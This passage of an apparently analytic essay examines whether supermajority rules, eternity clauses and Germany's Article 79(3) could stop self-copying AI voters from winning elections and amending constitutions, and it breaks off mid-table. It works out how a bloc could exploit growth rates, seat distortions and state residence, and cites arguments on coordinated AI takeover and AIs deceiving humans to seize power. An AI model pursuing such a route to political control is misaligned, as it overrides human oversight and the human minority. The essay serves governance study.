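# Constitutional entrenchment and militant democracy as barriers to AI electoral majorities

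## What is an AI electoral majority, and which constitutional defences might meet it?

An AI electoral majority is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems have the right to vote, cast more than half the votes in a polity and vote largely together. No AI system can vote in any country today. The idea comes from philosophers who write about the moral status of AI, and it rests on the fact that software is easy to copy. A group of voters that could multiply within months might win elections and then legally rewrite the constitution.

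Constitutions contain defences against majorities that would use lawful power to dismantle the constitutional order, though their drafters had human majorities in mind. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for any change to their text, and some make certain provisions unamendable. Courts in many countries can strike down laws, and in a few, constitutional amendments too. Some democracies also restrict the political rights of people who would use those rights to abolish democracy. Nobody knows whether these defences would hold against an electorate that can double in size. There are no AI voters to observe, so the evidence has to come from constitutional history, legal doctrine, arithmetic and a small literature on digital minds.

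The term "digital mind" means an AI system, or any other mind that runs on a computer, that is assumed for the sake of argument to have interests that count morally. If AI systems have no such interests, there is little reason to give them the vote, and the obvious defence is to withhold it. If they do, withholding the vote permanently is hard to justify, and it then matters what protects the humans who end up in the minority.

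### Five assumptions

The scenario needs five things to be true, and a reader can doubt any one of them while accepting the rest.

1. A legislature, a court or a referendum gives AI systems the vote by lawful means.
2. AI systems, or the people who own them, can make copies fast enough to rival the number of human voters.
3. Each copy has a vote of its own.
4. The copies vote as a bloc, meaning that they largely vote the same way.
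5. The bloc wants to change the constitution in ways that human voters would resist.

Copying is the best-supported route to an AI electoral majority. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that anyone with the hardware can reproduce software quickly and exactly, and that firms can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. The copies would also be mature from the start, whereas humans in most countries cannot vote until they are eighteen. Applying the same voting age to the copies would delay their votes for a while, but the paper also supplies an argument against such a rule. A digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, so its calendar age would be a poor measure of its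 maturity.

Ordinary democratic principles cause a problem when voters can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds made up an enormous supermajority of the population, these principles would entitle them to political control, including control of property law and of transfer payments such as pensions and benefits. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they expect that constitutions would change so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest that the creator of a duplicate might have to share its own vote with the copies. A rule that people would accept for themselves, in their view, may also be acceptable for digital minds with the same ability. That answers the charge of discrimination quite well, since the rule depends on the ability to copy oneself, whatever the mind runs on.

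*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of explicitly tentative claims, proposes that once someone can mass-produce dependable supporters for any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of such minds. It adds that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they have the same moral status as other minds, to remove the incentive to make them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. The worry predates today's chatbots. *Ideas wanted*, a Less Wrong post from Bostrom's Oxford institute, asked what would happen to one person, one vote if software could run human minds and copy them repeatedly.

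Writers who take AI votes seriously mostly advise against giving each copy a full vote, but a legislature that enfranchised AI systems in a hurry might do so anyway, because equal votes are the default in every modern democracy. The alternatives also require deciding what counts as one mind, which nobody has settled. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025, and some respondents pointed to the difficulty of counting parallel instances of one program, minds that merge or erase their memories, and dormant copies that wake now and then. An electoral registrar would face all of these cases immediately. Vote-sharing also depends on establishing ancestry, and an owner who alters each copy slightly can claim that none of them is a copy.

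Whether AIs would vote as a bloc depends on what kind of goals they have. Bostrom and Shulman note in the *Propositions* that copying an AI with non-indexical goals yields a population of identically motivated agents. A goal is indexical if it refers to whoever holds it. An AI that wants a particular forest to survive has a non-indexical goal, and ten million copies of it would want the same forest to survive, so copying it almost automatically creates a voting bloc. If an AI instead wants money for itself, its copies are its rivals. AIs with indexical goals like this would still share some interests as a class, such as cheap electricity, but they could split over much else, as human voters do.

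The bloc might also vote for somebody else's goals. Copies cost money, and respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey widely expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade. An AI electoral majority could therefore carry out the politics of a firm, a party or one rich person. This would make no difference to whether the bloc had enough votes to amend a constitution, though it may matter a good deal for whether those votes deserve respect.

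Shulman and Bostrom's example of a basic income gives the most concrete reason such a bloc might want constitutional change. Suppose the state pays every citizen the same stipend out of taxes. As digital minds multiply, the equal share shrinks towards what a digital mind needs to keep running, which may be far less than a human needs for food. Humans would want a guaranteed minimum or a privileged share, and digital voters would have a legitimate grievance against either. This conflict could arise without malice. In principle, designers could avoid it by building digital minds that favour protections for humans, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss deliberately creating a supermajority of such minds. They concede that engineering a voter's preferences to secure its consent may be objectionable in itself.

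MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that granting AI systems more freedoms could make a coordinated takeover much easier, because the systems would start with more power. They add that it could also give the systems less reason to deceive humans and seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly. Both effects are clearest in the case of voting rights. A constitution that gave AI voters no lawful way to get anything they wanted would keep the danger of enfranchising them but lose most of the benefit, so the strictest defence is not obviously the safest.

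### Law and opinion in 2026

The law is moving away from enfranchising AI, at least in the United States. WIRED's *People Marrying Chatbots* (2026) counted 23 state bills since 2022 on the rights that AI systems could legally hold, and four states with laws that deny AI legal personhood. The first of these laws was section 5-346 of Idaho's code, which the law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates to 1 July 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Only the Tennessee law specifically targets machines, excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of a person. The other three list AI alongside things such as animals and inanimate objects. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, the Idaho and Utah laws bar government entities from recognising an AI as a legal person.

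Sponsors of bans on AI personhood do not seem to have had AI electorates in mind. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm, and reports that some sponsors of the enacted bans gave religious reasons. The movement began among Republicans, but *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky is introducing her own bill, partly to stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

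A legal person can hold rights and duties, own property and go to court, but does not necessarily have the right to vote. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Idaho and Utah already recognise corporations as legal persons, and corporations do not elect the legislature in either state. The bans on AI personhood remove a likely step towards the vote but do not change the rules on who may vote.

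A statute lasts only until a later legislature repeals it by an ordinary majority. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) is therefore wrong to object that every law of this kind closes the question of AI personhood permanently. Politically, the question may still stay closed for a long time, given that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. The four bans can keep AI systems out of the electorate for as long as most human voters, or their representatives, want them out. If that majority ever admits them, AI systems will help choose every later legislature, including any that might wish to reverse the decision. A state that wanted its ban to survive a change of majority would have to write it into the constitution.

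For now, few voters support legal rights for AI. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a news article on a survey of 2,585 people in the first four days of June, reports that 77 per cent of registered voters thought AI should always remain a tool under human control, 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and about 12 per cent were unsure. Support for eligibility was 11 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans, and 21 per cent among respondents aged 18 to 29. The question did not mention voting, which would presumably have had even less support.

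Experts expect public opinion to soften once digital minds exist. Caviola and Saad asked them what share of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind, would favour civil rights for such minds beyond basic protection from harm. The median answer was 30 per cent, against 50 per cent for basic protection, and only a tenth of respondents expected a majority to favour civil rights. The survey's example of a civil right was self-ownership, a smaller step than the vote. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds likely or important, so the true figure could well be lower. Respondents also gave a median probability of 70 per cent that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote.

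The median respondent in the same survey thought that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together might have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that individual minds with vastly superhuman capacity would account for much of that total. Those two answers imply hundreds of millions of minds, mostly in a few powerful countries, while most citizens still oppose giving them civil rights. If digital minds got the vote after that point, they would be a majority at the first election, and human voters would have had no gradual growth to watch and react to.

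### Four defences

Entrenching a legal rule makes it harder to change than an ordinary statute. The most common method is a supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds of the votes, to change the constitution. In the United States, two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, must ratify it. Supermajority rules are meant to stop narrow or passing majorities by requiring a movement to win over many of its opponents and keep their support until the procedure is complete. A large and lasting majority can still change the constitution eventually. Drafters have generally accepted this because movements among human voters mostly grow by persuading people. A bloc of AI copies can grow without persuading anyone, and once it equals the human voters in number, it needs to double only once to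 hold two thirds of the vote.

An eternity clause makes certain provisions or principles unamendable, however many people vote to change them. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, which bars any amendment affecting the country's division into federal states or principles such as human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered 1933, when the Reichstag voted, by more than the two-thirds majority the Weimar constitution required, to let Hitler's government legislate alone. An eternity clause is meant to stop a majority from ending the constitutional order, even when it is large enough to amend the constitution and follows the correct procedure.

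Eternity clauses are limited by a distinction that the French revolutionary writer Emmanuel Sieyès made famous in 1789. Constituent power is a people's power to make a constitution, while the power to amend an existing one is a lesser power that the constitution itself confers. On the usual view, an eternity clause binds only the lesser power, and a people may still replace the whole constitution. With human electorates, this mostly concerns theorists and revolutionaries. With an AI electoral majority, it becomes a practical dispute about who the people are. If AI citizens belong to the people in Sieyès's sense, a majority of them might claim the right to replace the constitution. If they do not, their right to vote needs an explanation.

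Courts enforce both of these rules through judicial review, the power to strike down laws and, in some countries, constitutional amendments. In 1980, for example, India's Supreme Court struck down part of an amendment in which Parliament had declared its own amending power unlimited. Such review is meant to stop a government from ignoring the limits or redefining them so that they no longer apply. It works only while the judges are independent of the majority they restrain. A majority can gain control of a court, a process known as court capture, by appointing or dismissing judges or by changing their retirement age or the court's jurisdiction.

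Militant democracy acts earlier than the other three. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional scholar in American exile, coined the phrase in 1937 for the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to abolish it. West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the doctrine in 1952 when it banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party, while it was still small. The aim is to stop an anti-democratic movement before it has the votes to capture a court or amend a constitution. Courts judge the movement by its aims and conduct, so a bloc's size alone would not justify a ban. The doctrine also depends on there being an organisation that a court can dissolve. Human movements need parties to agree on a programme and get their supporters to the polls, but digital minds that share goals because they are copies of one another may be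 able to do both without a party.

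## How much time does a supermajority rule buy against a growing bloc of voters?

A two-thirds rule delays a united bloc of digital voters by only one doubling compared with simple majority rule, so the length of the delay depends on how fast the bloc grows. If the bloc doubles every year, humans gain a year. If it grew by 1 per cent a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world's human population, they would gain about seventy years, which is long enough for a movement to lose its leaders and for children to disagree with their parents.

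### The arithmetic

Suppose that H humans and D digital minds vote on an amendment. Let s be the share of the humans who vote for it, l the share of the digital voters who do, and q the share of all votes that the constitution requires. The yes votes number sH + lD out of a total of H + D, so the amendment passes when

sH + lD ≥ q(H + D).

Moving the terms in D to one side gives D(l − q) ≥ H(q − s). If l is larger than q, this becomes

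D/H ≥ (q − s)/(l − q).

D/H is the number of digital voters per human voter, and it rises as the bloc grows.

In the extreme case, every digital voter wants the amendment and every human opposes it, so s is 0, l is 1 and the condition reduces to D/H ≥ q/(1 − q). The bloc needs one digital voter per human for half of the votes, two for two thirds, three for three quarters and nine for nine tenths. Going from half of the votes to the threshold takes log2(q/(1 − q)) doublings of D/H, which is 1 for two thirds, 1.58 for three quarters and 3.17 for nine tenths.

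A bloc that starts with 1 per cent of the electorate has one vote for every 99 human votes, so it must double 6.6 times relative to the human vote to draw level. A two-thirds rule adds one more doubling, which lengthens the total time by only about 15 per cent. Most of the time that humans have therefore passes before the supermajority rule makes any difference. To add four doublings, a constitution would have to require 94 per cent of the votes, and to add ten, 99.9 per cent. Almost any small group could then block every amendment.

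Unanimity on both sides is unrealistic. Suppose instead that a fifth of the humans and nine-tenths of the digital voters support the amendment (s = 0.2, l = 0.9).

| Votes required | Digital voters per human, if s = 0 and l = 1 | Doublings after reaching half | Digital voters per human, if s = 0.2 and l = 0.9 | Doublings after reaching half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
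| Three quarters | 3 | 1.58 | 3.67 | 2.29 |
| Nine tenths | 9 | 3.17 | never | never |

With human allies, the amendment's supporters reach half of the votes sooner, when there are three digital voters for every four humans. They still need two digital voters per human to reach two thirds, because at that ratio the human allies exactly make up for the digital dissenters. As digital voters multiply, humans make up less of the total, and the yes vote rises towards nine tenths but never reaches it.

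A supermajority rule stops a divided bloc much more effectively than it delays a united one. If 60 per cent of digital voters want an amendment that all humans oppose, the amendment wins a simple majority once there are five digital voters per human, but it can never win two thirds, however many copies anyone makes. At 70 per cent support, it can win two thirds, but only at twenty digital voters per human, three doublings after it wins a simple majority at 2.5. The most important factor is whether the digital voters agree with one another. Bostrom and Shulman's point about non-indexical goals implies that this depends on what kind of minds people copy.

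Disagreement may not last, however, because factions can grow at different speeds. Suppose that the 60 per cent who favour the amendment double every year and the other 40 per cent every two years. After four years, 86 per cent of the digital voters favour it, though none has changed its mind. An owner with enough hardware could cause such a shift deliberately by copying only the supporters.

### When humans can no longer amend

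The same threshold also restrains humans. Under a two-thirds rule, digital voters who all oppose an amendment can block it once they cast more than a third of the votes, even if every human supports it. They reach a third when there is one digital voter for every two humans, one doubling of their numbers before they reach half. If only 80 per cent of humans support the amendment, the digital voters can block it once they cast more than a sixth of the votes.

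Between those two points, neither side can amend the constitution without some support from the other. The deadlock lasts two doublings under a two-thirds rule and 6.3 under a nine-tenths rule, because a stricter rule ends humans' power to amend alone sooner and also delays the bloc's. Humans who want to add a constitutional protection, such as a limit on the votes of copies, would need to do so before AI systems get the vote or very soon afterwards.

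A supermajority rule also protects only what the constitution covers. In most countries, ordinary law governs taxes, pensions and hardware ownership, so a bloc with just over half of the seats could rewrite those rules before its next doubling. The dispute over an equal basic income that Shulman and Bostrom describe would probably lead to legislation long before it led to a constitutional amendment.

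### How fast could the bloc double?

The nearest published figures concern AI computing capacity, which digital minds would need to run. *Data Insights*, a series from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also estimates that total AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling in under eight months.

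These rates can serve as an upper bound on the bloc's growth if every new chip runs digital voters and each voter always needs the same amount of computing. If the bloc doubled every nine months, it would grow from 1 per cent of the electorate to half in about five years. A two-thirds rule would then add nine months, a three-quarters rule fourteen months and a nine-tenths rule a little over two years. Real growth could be much slower, since copies cost money and chips are also used for other work.

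A bloc could outgrow this bound in two ways. First, software improves, so the same chip can run more copies each year. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for raw computing power. If the number of possible voters followed agentic capacity, it would double every five and a half months. Second, the owners of existing chips could switch them from other work to running voters. Annual growth figures would not predict such a switch, which might take a bloc from a few per cent of the electorate to a majority without any new chips.

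### Delay rules and election dates

Some constitutions make amendment slow as well as difficult. Maryland's constitution of 1776 required two successive legislatures to approve a change, and other constitutions have since adopted the same rule of two votes with an election between them. The Greek constitution forbids a new revision within five years of the last one. These delays are meant to make a majority prove that it can last, since a party elected because of public anger may lose its seats before the second vote.

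A growing bloc can easily meet a requirement that the legislature approve an amendment again after an election. If the bloc doubles every year, it will be 16 times as large after four years. A bloc that matched the human vote when the legislature first approved its amendment would then cast 94 per cent of the votes at an election four years later, and it would hardly matter whether humans had changed their minds in the meantime.

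A four-year wait still helps if the protections humans care about are already in the constitution. A supermajority rule delays a growing bloc by a fixed number of doublings, while a waiting period delays it by a fixed number of years, however fast it grows. If the bloc doubles every year, a four-year wait delays it longer than a nine-tenths rule does. If it doubles every month, the nine-tenths rule delays it by about three months and the wait still delays it by four years. Longer waits therefore work better against blocs growing this fast, though I expect constitutional lawyers would turn to higher thresholds first.

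Delay helps the growing bloc when humans need the amendment. Suppose humans want to limit the votes of AI copies, the limit must pass two simple-majority votes four years apart, and the bloc of copies doubles every year and opposes it. Even if every human supports the limit both times, it will fail at the second vote unless AI copies cast less than 6 per cent of the votes at the first. If the second vote requires two thirds, the figure is 3 per cent, so a society that waited until AI copies were a noticeable minority of voters would start the procedure too late.

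Elections have a similar effect even where the constitution imposes no delay. Suppose a country votes every four years and its bloc of digital voters doubles every year. If the bloc has one voter for every eight humans at one election, it casts 11 per cent of the votes. At the next election it casts two thirds, reaching a simple majority and a two-thirds supermajority on the same day. At this growth rate, a two-thirds rule holds the bloc off for another term only if the bloc overtakes the humans in the last year before an election, which has a one in four chance of happening if the timing is random.

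### Votes and seats

In many countries the legislature can amend the constitution without a referendum, so the threshold applies to seats. Electoral systems often give the largest party a bigger share of the seats than of the votes. In Hungary, where two thirds of the members of parliament can change the constitution, the Fidesz–KDNP alliance won that share of the seats with less than half the vote in both 2014 and 2018.

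In Hungary's 2010 election, the alliance of Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and the smaller Christian Democrats won 2,706,292 of 5,132,531 list votes, or 52.7 per cent, according to the official results attached to the OSCE's election-monitoring report. After the second round the alliance held 263 of the 386 seats, or 68 per cent, including one won jointly with another party. That was five more than two thirds, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre. Within about a year, the alliance had used those seats to adopt a new constitution.

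In April 2026 the same thing happened to Fidesz's disadvantage. The opposition party Tisza won 53.2 per cent of the list votes and 141 of 199 seats, or 71 per cent, according to the Budapest think tank Political Capital and other Hungarian civil society groups (2026). A two-thirds majority required 133 seats, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Most of the gap between votes and seats came from the single-member constituencies, where Tisza won 96 of 106. On the party lists it won only three more seats than Fidesz, despite a lead of 928,000 votes. Tisza won its constitutional majority under a system that, according to Political Capital, Fidesz had repeatedly altered in its own favour, for instance by redrawing constituency boundaries in 2024.

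If 53 per cent of the votes can win two thirds of the seats, a bloc needs only about 1.14 digital voters per human. It would reach that ratio less than a fifth of a doubling after parity, or roughly two months if it doubles every year. The delay could even disappear. In a simplified parliament with Hungary's 106 constituencies and 93 list seats, and with digital voters spread evenly across the country, just over half of the votes would win every constituency and half of the list seats, 153 of 199 in all. If the humans split their votes between two parties with 30 and 25 per cent, a bloc with the remaining 45 per cent would win about 148 seats. That is more than two thirds, so the bloc could amend the constitution before it became an AI electoral majority.

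Under a strictly proportional system, in which seats match votes, a bloc must still double in size to go from half the seats to two thirds, if the number of other voters stays the same. But in many countries an ordinary statute sets the electoral system, so a bloc with a bare majority of seats could introduce constituencies and win two thirds at the next election, unless a court stopped it.

Low human turnout also shortens the delay, because H and D in the formulas count votes and many humans do not vote. In the first round in Hungary in 2010, 64 per cent of registered voters turned out, and even the record turnout of 2026 was just under 80 per cent. If every digital voter took part while 64 per cent of humans did, the bloc would match the human vote about 0.64 of a doubling earlier than if all humans voted. That cancels nearly two thirds of the delay a two-thirds rule adds.

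### Where does a digital voter live?

The United States appears to have the strongest protection of this kind, because a national majority cannot outvote the states that refuse to ratify an amendment. But the rule counts states, which differ greatly in population. In the 2020 census, the 38 least populous states, which are enough to ratify, had about 134 million of the 331 million people in the fifty states, or 40 per cent.

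For simplicity, this estimate counts every resident as a voter. If digital voters could choose where to register, 134 million of them could match the human population of each of the 38 smallest states while making up only 29 per cent of voters nationally. They would reach that number 1.3 doublings before they equalled the humans nationally. Congress would be an obstacle, since the 38 smallest states elect far fewer than two thirds of the House of Representatives. But Article V of the US Constitution also lets the legislatures of 34 states demand a convention to propose amendments, a route nobody has yet used. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* reports that Justice Antonin Scalia dreaded such a convention because nobody could know what it would produce.

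Blocking an amendment takes even fewer voters, because any 13 states can do it. Scalia once calculated that less than 2 per cent of the population could block one, presumably by counting a bare majority in each of the smallest states, and he thought this made amendment too hard. The 13 smallest states together had fewer than 15 million residents in 2020. A mobile bloc of that size, about 4 per cent of the combined human and AI population, could match the humans in all of them and stop any amendment that limited its votes.

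If digital voters were spread across the states in proportion to the human population, they would outnumber human voters in all fifty states at about the same time. Requiring 38 states to ratify an amendment would then cause no more delay than requiring one, because the higher threshold matters only when states disagree.

How much time the three-quarters threshold buys depends on where digital voters legally reside, which no court has had to decide. If residence followed the hardware, copies might move between data centres in different states faster than election offices could update their registers, and a firm that wanted influence in Wyoming could build a data centre there. If residence followed the owner's place of incorporation, a great many digital voters would presumably live in Delaware, where large American companies often incorporate. Delaware would then have an enormous electorate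 but still count as one state out of fifty, so humans elsewhere could refuse to ratify indefinitely. This residence rule would protect them better than the three-quarters threshold, and it would work much like a cap on digital votes. Small states might not want it, however, if digital residents brought them tax revenue and more seats in the House.

### Do strict rules reduce amendment in practice?

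This arithmetic assumes that an amendment rule restrains the people who live under it. Political scientists disagree about whether it does. In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis (2025) sets out both sides and argues that amendment rules matter. His introduction cites Donald Lutz's 1994 study as the start of a line of research on constitutional rigidity, or how hard a constitution's text makes it to amend. That research found a negative correlation, sometimes weak, between rigidity and the frequency of amendment.

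Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) covers 790 past and present constitutions. Its measures of the formal rules were "never statistically significant" as predictors of amendment, and often pointed in the wrong direction. Amendment culture, meaning a population's shared attitudes towards changing its constitution, predicted change better. Germany and Japan are consistent with this explanation. An earlier ranking, cited in the California Law Review article *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, rates their constitutions as equally rigid and among the most rigid in the world. Yet Germany's parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan went over 75 years without amending its 1947 constitution.

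Ginsburg and Melton measure culture only roughly, by the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution rather than by surveying attitudes. The United States' score therefore comes from the Articles of Confederation, which were never amended. A previous constitution's amendment rate also reflects its amendment rule, which drafters often carry over into the new text. Some of the effect that Ginsburg and Melton credit to culture may therefore be due to the rules.

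Tsebelis starts from game theory, where the result depends on who the players are, what moves they can make and what each stands to gain. An amendment rule determines whose agreement a change requires, and change is rarer when those people want very different things. When a country amends its constitution more often than its rules would predict, he tries to explain the gap, which he calls time inconsistency, meaning that the country has drifted from its founders' intentions. This seems the better account of how a rule can restrain anyone, and it allows for countries like Germany, where the large parties have often agreed. Tsebelis also points out that institutions determine who the players are, and that adding players, as giving AI systems the vote would do, can change the result dramatically.

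Neither account gives much reason to think a supermajority rule would restrain an AI electoral majority. If Tsebelis is right, a two-thirds rule works by forcing people with different aims to agree, so it wouldn't stop a united bloc with two thirds of the votes. If Ginsburg and Melton are right, much of the restraint comes from habits that human voters have acquired over generations, and new voters may not share them. Today's language models learn from human writing, so digital minds might well acquire some respect for constitutions, and their designers could try to strengthen it. But anyone copying minds in order to amend the constitution would have a strong reason to choose ones without that respect.

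## What would an eternity clause forbid an AI majority to do?

On paper, an eternity clause would stop a united bloc of digital voters from abolishing elections or taking the vote away from humans, however many seats the bloc held. The bloc could still form an all-AI government and spend most of the budget as it liked. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law is the best clause to test because the country's constitutional court has ruled on it repeatedly.

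Many constitutions contain similar clauses. The constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai examined 742 constitutions and found that 212, or about 29 per cent, included unamendable provisions at some time. In their *Introduction* to a 2019 collection of articles, Lech Garlicki and Roznai report that most European constitutions in Michael Hein's dataset have such provisions. The figures differ partly because Roznai's total includes constitutions that are no longer in force, and drafters have used these clauses more often since the Second World War.

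Counting the countries with eternity clauses overstates how many have a useful defence. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, lists what drafters tend to make unamendable after a war or a dictatorship, including democracy and human rights but also the monarchy, the national territory and the official religion. A clause that preserves a monarchy would do little for a human minority.

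### What Article 79(3) protects

Article 79(3) rules out any amendment "affecting" the division of the federation into Länder (the sixteen federal states), their participation in principle in legislation, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20.

Article 79(3) covers only "amendments", meaning changes to the text of the Basic Law. These need two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Ordinary statutes must already comply with the whole Basic Law, so Article 79(3) matters only when a bloc can win two thirds in both chambers.

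The clause names Articles 1 and 20 but not the articles between them. Freedom of expression (Article 5), property (Article 14) and the rules for Bundestag elections (Article 38) are not listed, so a two-thirds majority can rewrite them as long as it preserves whatever dignity and democracy require. In the translation in DREDF's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, Article 1 makes human dignity "inviolable" and obliges all state authority to protect it. Article 20 describes Germany as "a democratic and social federal state" and derives all state authority from the people, who exercise it through elections and other votes and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. It also binds the legislature to the constitutional order, and the government and the courts to law and justice.

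The eternity clause preserves a federation of Länder but no particular Land within it, because Article 29 allows a federal law to redraw the borders of the Länder, subject to referendums in the areas concerned. Humans who kept a majority in a few Länder could block amendments in the Bundesrat for a time, but they could not count on those Länder keeping their borders.

A fourth paragraph, added to Article 20 in 1968, gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Most commentators think that Article 79(3) does not protect this paragraph, because only the founders, and not a later amending majority, could make a provision unamendable. If they are right, human legislators could not permanently reserve a share of power for humans by adding a new paragraph to Article 20, because a later two-thirds majority could repeal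 it.

### How the Constitutional Court has read the clause

How much the clause forbids depends largely on the word "affecting", which the Federal Constitutional Court first interpreted narrowly in 1970. The case concerned a 1968 amendment to Article 10, which protects private communications. The amendment allowed the state to intercept people's post and telephone calls without ever telling them, and it let the legislature replace the courts with review bodies of its own choosing. Five judges upheld the amendment and three dissented. The majority reasoned that Article 79(3) exists to stop a legislature from abolishing the substance of the constitutional order by formally legal means. In their view, an amendment does not "affect" a principle if it respects the principle in general and modifies it only for a special situation and for evidently good reasons. The dissenters thought the clause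 should also prevent gradual erosion.

In 2004 the Court considered a 1998 amendment to Article 13, which protects the home. The amendment let investigators bug a home where they believed someone suspected of an especially serious crime was staying, normally on the order of three judges. A majority upheld it but read it together with the guarantee of human dignity, which in their view protects a core of private life absolutely. Police therefore had to stop listening when, for example, a suspect talked intimately with a spouse. The Court struck down much of the statute implementing the amendment. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the amendment itself and objected that the majority had saved it by adding limits its drafters had left out.

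Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave its fullest account of what the clause protects in its Lisbon judgment of 2009. Politicians and other citizens had challenged Germany's approval of the Treaty of Lisbon, which extended the European Union's powers. The Court let the treaty stand but held that a related German statute gave parliament too little say in European decisions. It also held that nobody may balance democracy against other legal interests, and that the founders gave no constitutional body "a mandate to dispose of the identity of the constitution". Schonberger (2009) observes in *Lisbon* that the argument rests essentially on the Court's interpretation of Article 79(3).

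In Lisbon, the Court also treated the right to vote as a right to have the principle of democracy respected, so any eligible voter can ask it to review a breach of that principle. A single human voter could therefore challenge an AI majority's amendment even if no party or state government joined in.

The Court did not strike down an amendment in any of these three cases. The language of Lisbon is uncompromising, but in the surveillance judgments the Court accepted serious intrusions that came with reasons and safeguards. An AI majority with competent lawyers would presumably attach both to its own amendments, which would help them pass the 1970 test.

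### Does the clause keep AI systems out of the electorate?

The closest precedent concerns foreign residents. West Germany recruited many foreign workers between 1961 and 1973, officially as temporary guests, and most of them stayed. At the end of 1988 about 4.5 million foreigners lived there, 7.3 per cent of the population, and a year earlier they made up 24 per cent of Frankfurt's residents (Neuman 1992, *We are the People*). German nationality followed parentage, not place of birth, so their children and grandchildren were often foreigners too.

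In 1989 the German states of Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg gave some foreign residents a vote in local elections. Opponents argued that this violated popular sovereignty, since Article 20 derives all state authority from "the people", which did not include foreigners. On 31 October 1990 the Constitutional Court agreed and struck down both laws. A legal opinion on the University of Augsburg's website explains that the Court read "the people" in Article 20(2) as the German people, defined by nationality. A paper from Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, also includes the people whom Article 116(1) puts on the same footing, mainly refugees and expellees of German ethnic origin.

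An AI system without German nationality could not vote in federal or state elections, but ordinary statutes decide who gets that nationality. According to a statement to the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, the Court itself suggested that a legislature could bring the voters closer to the governed by making naturalisation easier. A simple majority in the Bundestag could therefore extend the vote through nationality law, although the two states could not do so through electoral law. The 1990 reasoning does not limit how many new citizens this could create.

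The paper for the Berlin parliament also reports that in 1990 the Court thought a proposed amendment giving some foreigners a local vote would not breach Article 79(3). A submission to the Bundestag points out that this remark concerned only citizens of other European Community states. Germany later made that change, and Article 28(1) now lets citizens of other member states vote in municipal and county elections. This could give AI systems a second route to the vote. If another member state gave them citizenship, and they could establish residence in Germany, they might claim a vote in German towns without any decision by the Bundestag. The German interior ministry's page *Foreign nationals' right to vote and stand for election* confirms that federal and state elections remain closed to foreigners.

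The argument that Article 79(3) bars AI voters is stronger if it rests on dignity rather than nationality. In Lisbon the Court derived the right to free and equal participation in public authority from human dignity. If membership of the people depends on human dignity, the legislature cannot admit beings that lack it, even by granting them citizenship. But a reason to include every human citizen is not necessarily a reason to exclude everyone else. Judges could also answer that the drafters of 1949 wrote "human" to rule out distinctions between people and were not considering other kinds of mind. The argument might persuade a court already worried that AI copies would outnumber human voters, but existing case law does not require courts to accept it.

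The Basic Law's strongest barrier to an AI majority may be its voting age, which Article 79(3) does not protect. Article 38(2) gives the vote to any person who has reached the age of eighteen. On a literal reading, a digital mind switched on in 2030 could not vote in a Bundestag election until 2048. That is a much longer delay than a two-thirds rule adds for a bloc that doubles every year. But the age limit only postpones the bloc's growth, since all the copies made in one year come of age together. A lawyer for the copies would also argue that a copy of a twenty-year-old mind is itself twenty years old. Until the first digital voters came of age, only humans could relax the rule, though Shulman and Bostrom's objection to it might persuade them to do so.

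### Six measures

Suppose that AI systems have become German citizens, vote as a bloc, and hold two thirds of each chamber. The conclusions below follow from the case law, though no court has considered these measures in this setting.

| Measure | Under Article 79(3) | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish elections | Barred | Article 20(2), under which the people rule through elections |
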